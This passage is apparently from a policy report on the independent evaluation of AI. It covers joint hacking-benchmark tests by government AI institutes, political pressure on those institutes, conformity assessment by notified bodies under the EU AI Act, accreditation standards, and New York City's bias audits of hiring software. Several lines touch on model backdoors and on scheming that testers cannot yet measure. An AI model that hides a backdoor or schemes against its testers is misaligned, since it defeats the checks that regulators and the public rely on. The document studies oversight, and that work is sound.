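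Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It ran two models on tasks in nine languages and used two other models to judge the results. Speakers of each language then checked those judgments. France and South Korea ran their own variations.

The United Kingdom led the hacking strand, which yields the most information about test settings. British, Australian and EU testers ran two models, labelled E and F, on 40 professional-level exercises from the Cybench benchmark and 79 exercises from another called Intercode. They began with common settings. Each model had ten attempts at each exercise and up to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, was 0.7. The teams then changed one setting at a time:

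| Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Intercode or Cybench | Model E solved 67.5% or 10.5%; Model F solved 56.5% or 8.2% |
| Temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, on Intercode | Model E's score fell by 39%; Model F was much less sensitive |
| Token limit from 2.5 to 5 million | Negligible gain for Model E on Cybench |
| Removal of one programming tool | No significant effect, but the models used far more tokens |
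| Different instructions | No significant effect |

The choice of benchmark mattered most, so readers can learn little from a result such as "solved two-thirds of the hacking exercises" unless they know which exercises were used.

Temperature can mislead testers in a subtler way. At higher temperatures, Model E tried many more different commands and succeeded less often. Model F had other settings that limited how unusual its choices could be, which probably prevented the same decline. Two laboratories that both reported a temperature of 1.15 could get different results if they had set those other controls differently.

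Chance also affected the results. On about half of the Intercode exercises (39 of 79 for Model E and 45 for Model F), the model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. Two teams that tried each exercise only once would therefore have got different lists of solvable exercises. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so a tester with little money could reasonably stop at five.

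Some failures came from faults in the tests, which a tester who looked only at the scores would not have found. The instructions for one exercise referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. In another, both models failed all ten times, apparently because the test machine could not download a file that the analysts could open in an ordinary browser. Seah and colleagues warn that such faults may have made the models look less capable than they were.

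Neither E nor F gained much beyond a million tokens. E often ran out of tokens on Cybench, but mostly because it repeated itself, so a bigger allowance did not help. However, AISI's later warning about tests with small token budgets suggests that stronger models make better use of a large budget than E and F did. If so, an allowance that was ample for E and F could be too small to show much of what a newer model can do, and testers have to find the right budget again for each generation of models.

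The exercise was incomplete as an interlaboratory comparison. The teams ran the common settings to check that their setups were consistent, but divided the variations among themselves instead of all repeating each one. This was an efficient way to learn which settings matter, but it provides much less evidence of whether the British and Australian teams would independently reach the same score for a model new to both. The organisers treated the scores as secondary to the method.

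The exercises also did little to show that every member can run tests. Adan and colleagues found that in all three, the institutes that led the exercise also ran the models. Members that only translated or annotated received training and contributed usefully, but the exercises did not check whether their laboratories could run tests.

In July 2026 the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed its first guide to good practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guide covers how to keep evaluations comparable in the settings used to run the model and the rules for scoring its answers. With those agreed, the network could send one model to all ten members, have each test it without seeing the others' results, and publish how much the results differed.

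### The argument for a government tester

A government institute has no clients to lose. Because it answers to ministers and ultimately to voters, it has a better claim than a nonprofit to decide which dangers the public should worry about. It can also combine a model's test results with intelligence about who might misuse the model.

Companies have reasons to trust a government institute like AISI with dangerous access. They let AISI test models without the filters applied to ordinary customers, and AISI has found dozens of weaknesses before the models were released. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers, which could help AISI act as an honest broker between them.

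Perhaps most important, a government tester can pass a finding to people with the power to act on it, even if the finding is too sensitive to publish. METR often cannot do this. Transformer reports that AISI's work feeds into regulation and that AISI works with other agencies. But the same article shows that a government tester's findings can have little effect in practice. CAISI had apparently tested the technology behind Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the US government imposed export controls on them, yet its results seem to have had little influence on the decision, which senior officials and business leaders fought over among themselves.

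### Access that companies and other governments can withdraw

An institute that charges no fees still needs the developer's cooperation. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. AISI had paused its riskiest hacking tests at the time, which may be part of the reason. Anthropic did let METR test the same model, so a developer can choose between government and private testers, just as it can choose among private ones.

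Later that month, on 25 September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, covered reports that the White House had asked US developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, but the episode exposed a weakness that no conflict-of-interest policy can fix. Nearly all the models that AISI most wants to test belong to companies in another country, and even a British law might not make those companies hand over a model that the US government wanted withheld.

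### Political control

CAISI's difficulties in 2026 came mostly from its own government. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took details of the new testing agreements off its website without explanation. The halt to publications came in June.

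A government can reasonably want a director with no recent ties to a company that the institute will test, and Bak-Coleman's argument about past jobs would support some caution. But nobody presented the director's removal as the result of a general rule about conflicts of interest. The order to stop publishing is harder to defend, because it kept the public from seeing results they had paid for. A company that suppressed an evaluator's report would risk another evaluator repeating the test, but outsiders may lack the access they need to repeat a test when a government silences its own institute.

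As of July, no law defined CAISI's duties. Such a law would make it harder for a later administration to sideline CAISI. Some members of Congress have also discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. That would remove one conflict of interest, but the energy and defence departments, which members have suggested as alternatives, have their own interests in powerful AI.

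Government pay is a longer-term problem. The institutes have recruited well so far, but employees who could earn far more at a developer need other reasons to stay, such as interesting work, early access to AI systems and influence. A public body that loses this access or its right to publish may then lose those employees.

### What the institutes leave to others

Even a well-funded institute with guaranteed access would leave most AI systems untested. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) states that AISI's work "focuses specifically on security risks posed by advanced AI" and on evaluations by developers, rather than assurance across the whole chain of companies that build, supply and use AI. The hospital with the CV tool could not ask AISI to check whether the tool ranks nurses fairly. AISI might have tested the language model inside the tool, but that test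 would have measured the model's ability to help a hacker or a terrorist.

This division of labour is sensible, since secret intelligence is little help in judging job applications and a private firm can do that work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI go a little further by helping private assurance firms become trusted suppliers, with the UK's national accreditation service vouching for their competence. They accept that ministers would first have to widen AISI's mandate, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff.

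In the United States, the White House has preferred to let industry make its own arrangements. An executive order of 2 June led to a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, and officials finished the framework by August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, stresses that companies can choose whether to take part.

In September a White House official defended this approach to Axios, saying of the companies, "These people are not 12-year-olds." The official argued that developers have the most expertise, should first agree among themselves on what they want, and can slow down their own models if they think the danger is so great. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) also reports that some White House officials see the existing evaluators as too close to the leading companies.

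The official is right about where most of the expertise lies, but each company has a reason to wait for the others, because a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not. The complaint about existing evaluators is also a reason not to leave the matter to industry, since the companies would then choose the evaluators. CAISI could provide testers the companies had not picked, but on $15 million a year it could not test every important model in depth.

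## Accredited bodies under the EU AI Act

AISI and CAISI test frontier models by agreement, and a developer can refuse. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will instead require providers of some AI systems to get a certificate from an outside organisation, called a notified body, before selling those systems. Notified bodies are testing or certification organisations that an EU member state has designated, and the EU has long used them for products such as lifts and medical devices.

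Unlike METR and its peers, a notified body must prove its independence and competence to a public authority. But notified bodies will examine far fewer AI systems than many summaries of the Act suggest, and the rules requiring their use will not apply before December 2027.

### Which systems need a notified body

The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for others that it classes as high-risk. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported that notified bodies "will be involved in assessing high-risk AI systems". This holds for many medical devices, which were Taylor's subject, but not for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current rules:

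| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied the EU's technical standards or specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions | As above, but a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body |
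| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and elections | The provider |
| AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires |

The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and in seven of them providers assess their own systems. The CV tool falls under employment, which is one of the seven. Its vendor would check its own quality management system, compare its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirm that it had built the tool as documented. It would then sign a declaration, put the EU's CE mark on the tool and enter it in an EU database. No outsider would have to look at the tool first, though an authority could investigate later.

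A public hospital would also have to assess the CV tool's effect on people's rights before first using it, including which groups it might harm and how staff would oversee it. The tool would therefore get first-party and second-party assessments, but no third-party assessment.

Even in biometrics, assessment by a notified body may be optional. Harmonised standards are European technical standards written at the European Commission's request, and the law presumes that a provider who follows them meets the requirements they cover. Once these standards exist, a provider of face-recognition software can apply them in full and assess itself. The Act also leaves out systems that only confirm that people are who they say they are, such as passport gates.

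For AI inside other products, the Act uses the assessment procedure set by the law on each product. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that this neglects risks specific to AI. Under EU toy law, for example, whether a toy needs an outside assessment depends largely on whether its maker has followed the relevant standards, and much less on what a chatbot inside the toy might tell a child. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, which would gain work from stricter rules, but their criticism seems fair.

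The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas. It must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A shortage of testers is therefore a legal reason to leave providers to assess themselves.

### A face-recognition system goes through assessment

Suppose a company sells cameras that identify banned supporters in a football crowd, in a country that allows this. The company has not fully applied harmonised standards, so it needs a notified body. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the procedure closely follows an existing one for other products, in which the notified body approves both the maker's quality system and the product's design.

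The body first examines the company's quality system, its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. It might check who must approve a new version of the matching software, and what happens when a stadium reports a wrong match.

The technical documentation comes next. It must describe where the training data came from, how the company tested the system and how accurate it is for particular groups of people, and it must include signed and dated test reports. If the company tested 500 older women who were not on the banned list and had no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6% by the 3/n rule. At that rate, staff could wrongly stop 24 of 4,000 older women attending a match, so the body might reasonably want a bigger test.

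The body's access to the system grows in stages:

1. It can see the training and test data in full, where relevant and only as far as its task requires. It may have to do this remotely.
2. It can demand more evidence or more tests from the company. If the company's tests do not satisfy it, the body must run adequate tests itself.
3. It can examine the trained model, including its parameters (the numbers that the model learned in training), only after exhausting every other reasonable way to check compliance. It also has to give reasons for the request.

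These rights are stronger than anything METR has had, because the company cannot get its certificate without cooperating. The third stage may never be necessary for the stadium cameras, since a tester can count false alarms without seeing the parameters. That stage matters more for faults that ordinary tests are unlikely to trigger, such as a backdoor that makes the system ignore one particular face. A body that suspected such a backdoor would first have to show that it could not settle the question without examining the parameters.

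If the system passes, the company gets a certificate valid for up to four years. If it fails because of its training data, the company has to retrain it before applying again. The company must also tell the body about any later change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether to reassess the system or add to the certificate. Changes the company planned and documented at the start do not require a new assessment. This is a sensible way to handle software that keeps learning, provided the body examines the plan closely.

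The body also carries out periodic audits and can visit the company's premises. Such audits can fail, as they did with the breast implant maker PIP, which French inspectors found in 2010 had been using industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, had approved PIP's quality system and visited repeatedly, but had not tested the implants themselves. EU law on medical devices now requires some unannounced audits, while the AI Act's procedure requires only periodic ones, although the body may run extra tests during them.

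### What a notified body has to prove

A notified body must be independent of the provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. The competitor rule closes a gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. The body, its top managers and its assessors cannot be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI, except for systems the body needs for its own operations. They also cannot sell consultancy that might compromise their judgement. A firm like Accenture, which earns money by installing the AI it evaluates, would struggle to meet these rules.

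However, the Act sets no waiting period for assessors who used to work for the provider. It also generally lets the provider choose and pay the body, much as polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors under the old system there. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised this contractual tie. Two rules make it harder to shop around for a lenient body. The provider has to declare that it has not made the same application elsewhere, and a body that refuses a certificate has to tell the other notified bodies. A company can still try a second body after a refusal, but that body should know about the refusal.

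The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, introduced a different arrangement that will apply to some systems from the largest technology companies. For example, if a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for the assessment. The Commission delegates the work to a notified body, and the provider pays for it. This arrangement is closer to the reformed system in Gujarat, where someone other than the plant chose the auditor, but it will cover few systems.

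The Act requires a notified body to have enough technical, legal and scientific staff permanently available, and they must have experience with the relevant types of AI and data. The body can subcontract tests if the provider agrees, but its own staff must know enough to judge the subcontractor's work. It also needs adequate cybersecurity, liability insurance and a way to keep up with new standards.

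Staff must keep what they learn secret, except from the authority that supervises them. The public EU database will show a copy of the certificate for most systems, but the Act does not require the body to publish its test results. This is nearly the opposite of the AI Evaluator Forum's position that the right to publish is essential. Secrecy is easier to defend here, because the supervising authority can demand all the documents and withdraw the body's designation. But the stadium, or a supporter whom the cameras wrongly identified, will learn little about how the system performed in testing.

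### How accreditation checks competence

A body seeking designation applies to the notifying authority in its own country, the agency responsible for assessing and monitoring such bodies. It can support its application with an accreditation certificate or with other evidence of competence. Accreditation is quicker because the Commission and the other member states then have two weeks to object instead of two months.

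Each EU country has one national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority. Its assessors use a different international standard for each kind of work:

- **ISO/IEC 17025** covers laboratories. The assessors watch staff carry out tests, check the equipment and trace results in finished reports back to the raw data.
- **ISO/IEC 17065** covers organisations that certify products. It requires someone who did not evaluate the product to decide whether it gets a certificate.
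- **ISO/IEC 17021-1** covers organisations that certify management systems, the policies and procedures by which a company runs its work.

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes what a management system for AI should contain, including assigned responsibilities and regular risk assessments. Since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set rules for the organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, such as what their auditors need to know about AI.

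Laboratory accreditation in this field is quite new. Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU* reports that France's accreditation body accredited CLR Labs under ISO/IEC 17025. The company said it was the first biometric laboratory in Europe to receive this accreditation from a European national accreditor.

### The UK accreditation service's pilot

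The UK is outside the EU system, but a pilot by its national accreditation service, UKAS, shows how an accreditor learns to judge work in a new field. The pilot covers organisations that certify companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS first set up a technical committee to define good certification, and hired AI specialists on contract.

It then began to witness assessments in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and India. In a witnessed assessment, the accreditor's staff accompany the certifier's auditors on a real audit and watch how they work. They can record failings that a review of an auditor's CV would not reveal, such as when an auditor accepts, without asking to see any results, a company's statement that it checks its models for bias.

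By September 2025, seven certifiers, including BSI, Intertek and LRQA, were close to finishing the UKAS process, and another 12 had started. The UK government, however, has chosen to begin its own assurance policy with professional standards for individuals.

For these certificates, UKAS checks the certifier, the certifier checks the company's management system, and the company tests its own product. If the vendor of the CV tool held such a certificate, the hospital would know that the vendor had a procedure for finding bias, but not how much bias the procedure had found or whether the test was any good. ISO/IEC 42001 certification also does not by itself show compliance with the AI Act.

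### Validating methods and adding new ones

Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory that uses a published standard method must show that it can perform the method properly. If it develops its own method, or uses a standard one outside its intended purpose, it must also validate the method, which means gathering evidence that the method measures what it should.

A laboratory could validate a test for the stadium cameras by filming volunteers whose identities it knows and counting the missed and false matches. It could then measure how much the results change with lighting and camera angle, estimate the uncertainty, and ask a second laboratory to repeat the test. If the second laboratory found three times as many false matches with the same cameras, the method would not be ready.

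This works because the laboratory knows who is in each picture. Testers have no known correct answers to check the CV tool's rankings against, or the results of Apollo's search for hidden misbehaviour at OpenAI.

Accreditation normally covers a fixed list of methods, and adding one requires another assessment. A flexible scope avoids this. The accreditor examines how the laboratory develops and validates methods, then sets a boundary, such as measuring the accuracy of face recognition in video. Within that boundary, the laboratory can validate a new method and start using it at once. It keeps a list of added methods, and the accreditor checks a sample at a later visit. Food laboratories use flexible scopes to add newly important pesticides to their tests.

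A flexible scope is probably fast enough for face recognition. If supporters started wearing masks, a laboratory could validate a set of masked faces without waiting for permission. The laboratory would need a fresh assessment if the company added a language model that described suspicious behaviour in the crowd, because that needs a different kind of test.

For frontier models, a flexible scope removes the paperwork but leaves the main delay, which is validation. A laboratory would have to revalidate settings such as the token limit for each new generation of models. The accreditor might not check this work for up to two years, and by then the laboratory could have used a faulty method on several generations.

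A notified body's legal designation is less flexible than its accreditation. The 2026 regulation created 22 codes that define what each body may assess: 11 for types of product, three for types of biometric system and eight for the underlying technology. A body assessing the stadium cameras would need the codes for remote identification and for machine learning on images and video. A body that wants another code has to go through the notification procedure again. This should not happen often because the technology codes are broad, but their breadth also makes them a weak guide to a body's skills. For example, AI agents share a code with every other emerging technology that has no code of its own.

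### Late standards, missing authorities and few bodies

In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to write the harmonised standards for high-risk AI by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The lack of standards increases demand for notified bodies, because biometric providers can assess themselves only if they have harmonised standards or common specifications to apply. It also makes each assessment harder. For example, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and without a standard the notified body has to decide what level is appropriate for a system used in a stadium.

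National governments were late as well. They had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that designate notified bodies and those that supervise the market. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act, counted nine of the 27 member states with both kinds of authority in place. Twelve had only proposed authorities or appointed one of the two, and six had appointed neither.

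Some testing companies have announced accreditations before governments have designated them. In March 2026 BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation council to assess remote identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. The testing company DEKRA said it had received such an accreditation from the same council. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reported its claim to be the first "officially authorized organization" for this work.

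An accredited company can issue certificates under the Act only after a member state designates it. A body established in the Netherlands would have to apply to a Dutch authority, but in June the Dutch government had only published draft legislation to appoint that authority.

In October 2025, Team-NB, which represents the bodies that assess medical devices, had warned the Commission that a shortage of notified bodies could "massively hinder" the Act and delay new products, Taylor reported. It feared that overly detailed rules on qualifications would force bodies to hire many more specialists, and that unclear requirements would lead developers to submit incomplete applications, which take longer to review. Team-NB asked the EU to rely on its members' existing designations and to consider compensating them for higher costs. These requests would clearly benefit its members, but the members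 had already been through a similar redesignation under the newer medical device laws and knew what it involved.

The European Parliament and Council accepted much of this diagnosis. Their regulation of July 2026 cites late standards and late authorities as reasons to postpone the high-risk rules, and makes it easier for existing bodies to take on AI:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for the eight listed areas apply from | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
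| Rules for AI in other products apply from | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Applications by bodies that also seek designation under product law | Separate procedures | One application and one assessment, where the product law allows it |
| AI in machinery | Mainly under the AI Act | Mainly under machinery law |

For 18 months, bodies already designated under product laws can also assess the AI in those products, if an authority has checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The 18 months end about half a year before the product rules take effect, so the arrangement will mostly benefit manufacturers who want an early certificate. A body that applies at the last minute will have about six months to complete the designation procedure.

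The delay gives everyone time to prepare, but some systems may never need an assessment as a result. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the company sold its first stadium cameras in November 2027, it could keep selling the same design to private stadiums for years without a certificate. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Many providers will lose the exemption because software changes often, but the exemption gives them a reason to put off improvements.

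### General-purpose models: outside evaluators without accreditation

The Commission itself supervises general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT under the Act, and notified bodies and accreditation have no role in those rules. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission would gain the power to demand access to frontier models on 2 August 2026, and that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. AISI has far more technical staff but no power to demand access.

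The main guidance for developers is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. Evaluators qualify if they have expertise in the relevant risk and experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. No authority has to confirm any of this before they start, so the developer is the first to judge whether its evaluator is qualified.

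The Code lets a developer go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the new model is similar to, or at least as safe as, one already shown to be safe. The second is when the developer searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and finds nobody suitable. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is realistic, given how few qualified evaluators exist, but a developer that offers poor terms could end up with no applicants and so qualify for it.

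One good reason not to require full accreditation yet is that accreditors need agreed methods to assess against, and nobody has an agreed way to measure whether a model is scheming. A strict requirement could exclude METR and Apollo while admitting firms that are better at paperwork than at testing models. The Code lets evaluators use a new test as soon as they have written it, but this means they may use it before anyone independent has checked whether it works.

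Some parts of an evaluator's work would be easier to accredit. Even before anyone settles how to measure scheming, an assessor could check whether the evaluator isolates its test machines, controls its access keys, keeps complete transcripts and reports uncertainty. Irregular's open internet connections and the theft of a key from METR were ordinary failures of isolation and key control.

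## New York City's required audits of hiring software

Under the EU AI Act, the vendor of the CV tool could assess it without involving an outsider, but a New York City hospital that used the tool to screen nurses might need a new report from an independent auditor every year. This requirement comes from Local Law 144, which the city council passed in November 2021 and the city began to enforce on 5 July 2023. New York City was the first jurisdiction to require outside bias audits of commercial hiring software. The law specifies what the auditor must calculate, but doesn't require the auditor to know anything about hiring, statistics or AI.

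### Which tools need an audit

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers "automated employment decision tools", programs that use machine learning or similar techniques to give each applicant a score, ranking, category or recommendation. The city's rules narrow this considerably. A tool counts only if the employer does one of three things with its output:

- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
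- uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

A hospital would need an audit if it made the CV tool's score worth half of an applicant's total and split the rest between an essay and references, but not if it used the same software and gave all three equal weight.

The law applies to screening at any stage of hiring or promotion. It does not cover searches for people who have not yet applied, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

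An employer must have had the tool audited within the past year. The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. These duties fall on the employer, not on the vendor that built the tool.

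### Who may carry out the audit

The rules define an independent auditor as "a person or group that is capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on the issues the audit covers. An auditor is not independent if it:

- has ever been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool
- works for the employer or the vendor at any point during the audit
- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either of them during the audit.

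The ban on audits by anyone who ever worked on the tool is stricter than AEF-1's checklist, which covers only current jobs. But a data scientist who left the vendor last month could still audit a tool that another team there built.

This definition concerns only independence. It requires no degree, exam, experience or accreditation, and the department keeps no list of approved auditors. An EU notified body, by contrast, must prove that its staff have experience with the relevant kind of AI. New York's rules also let the employer or vendor choose the auditor and do not stop the auditor from selling its client other services.

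### How the impact ratio works

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose the CV tool selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 80 women. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.25, so the women's impact ratio is 0.25/0.40 = 0.625. If the tool had selected women at the men's rate, it would have selected 32 instead of 20. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Asian women.

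The law sets no pass mark. US federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule of thumb: a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of discriminatory impact. The hospital's 0.625 is well below that, but Local Law 144 would let the hospital publish the figure and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

The ratio is also too uncertain to justify three decimal places. The standard error of its logarithm is √(0.60/40 + 0.75/20) = 0.23, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.40 to 0.98. This sample alone cannot rule out a true ratio above 0.8. The city does not require auditors to report an interval, and the department has set no standard for statistical significance.

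### What the ratio cannot show

An impact ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks good nurses. A useless tool that chose applicants at random would still have ratios close to 1 in a large sample. The required audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejected every applicant with a disability could get perfect ratios.

For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers use the median as their cut-off. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, so the ratio in the audit is 1. If an employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

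Pooled data can hide a problem at one employer. An employer can rely on an audit that combines several employers' data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The other employers can be hiring for different kinds of jobs. If the data on the hospital's 180 applicants were combined with data from employers that had selected 360 of 900 men and 368 of 920 women, the women's ratio would rise from 0.625 to 0.97.

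Small groups cause a different problem, because a single selection can change their ratio a lot. In a worked example in the city's rules, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors can leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but they still have to publish its numbers and justify the omission. This is statistically reasonable, but it means the smallest minorities get the least protection from the audit.

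### Scope: 18 audit reports from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

The study drew mainly on employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so its 5% rate may not hold for the whole city. The rate could also be too high for employers of this type, because the researchers added some employers they already knew had published audits.

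The low rate also does not prove that the other 95% broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might also have emailed its notices, or posted its report where a student could not find it. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot check this because they cannot see how much weight recruiters give to a score. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

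Employers may also be withholding bad results, though the evidence doesn't prove it. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below it. Some auditors' clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A low ratio could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer make a case against the employer, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines, which come to at most $547,500 a year if the city charges one violation a day.

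The results of a later and larger collection are closer to these than they look. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gathered 116 audits from 44 reports published up to early November 2024 and found that 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. A full audit contains about 23 ratios. If 9 in every 386 ratios were that low, as in the earlier study, and they fell at random, about 42% of audits would include at least one.

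Better auditors could do little about any of this, because the employer decides whether to hire one and whether to publish the report.

### Data access: vendors, missing records and guesses

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. They recruited interviewees partly through their own contacts, and some known auditors declined to take part, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of problems that arose than of how common they were.

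Many of the problems concerned access to data. The vendor often holds the records, but the law binds only the employer, so the auditor has to persuade the vendor to share them. Non-disclosure agreements blocked some auditors' access. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get the necessary data.

Some of the auditors' clients had never asked applicants about sex or ethnicity, and wrongly concluded that their tools could not be biased. Auditors reported that people in the field often guessed these details from applicants' names, although the city forbids inferred data. One client with no data on gender assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is.

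Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of at least some applicants. They calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants are of unknown sex, and all of them might be women, then the women's selection rate lies between

selected women/(all known women + x) and (selected women + x)/(all known women + x).

If the hospital also had 20 applicants of unknown sex, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 20/100 to 40/100. Their impact ratio could then be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, if the men's rate stayed the same. Researchers applied this method to the published audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That figure rests on a deliberately extreme assumption about the unknown applicants. When the researchers assumed instead that these applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to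 28%.

A skilled auditor would publish these bounds, which the law does not require, but could not recover answers that nobody had collected.

### Competence: random scores and impossible ratios

Auditors were responsible for some of the failures. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. The rules allow made-up test data when an employer has too few real records, and the department has set no requirements for such data, but random scores can't show how the tool treats applicants. In other reports, a group's selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants and selections printed in the same table.

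More than half of the audits (54%) contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible because the formula divides each group's rate by the highest rate. Most of these cases came from different interpretations of which groups could serve as the comparison, so the rules are partly responsible. A profession with agreed methods would probably have quickly settled which groups to use.

The people Groves and colleagues interviewed did not agree on what an auditor was. Their backgrounds included social statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology. Some only did the calculations, some prepared clients for an audit or advised them on reducing bias, and some certified that another firm had done its audit properly. At some employers, another department did early audits, though the rules exclude anyone who works for the employer.

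The auditor also has a lot of freedom over which records to use. One interviewee said of a client's data that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but insisted that the firm would never do so. Requiring auditors to pass a statistics exam would not prevent such selection, and might make a dishonest auditor better at it. Someone would have to check the auditor's choices, as technical staff did in Gujarat when they repeated the pollution measurements.

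A qualification for auditors would help most with faults that a trained person should recognise, such as random scores, wrong divisions and guessed ethnicities. The UK's planned professional standards for AI testers could eventually provide such a qualification.

### Enforcement: the Comptroller's review

The New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement in December 2025. The Comptroller judged enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

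The department had checked 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.)

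The 17 are potential violations, and the department might dispute some of them. Still, the gap is large, and these companies were the easy ones to check because they had all published something. Experts at the city's Office of Technology and Innovation could have helped, but the department did not consult them on possible violations. Because the law does not require auditors to be competent, it depends even more on the regulator being able to recognise a bad audit.

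The department relied mainly on complaints, but people had trouble making them. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public helpline, and 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even a working helpline would miss most violations, because applicants rarely know that software contributed to their rejection, let alone how much.

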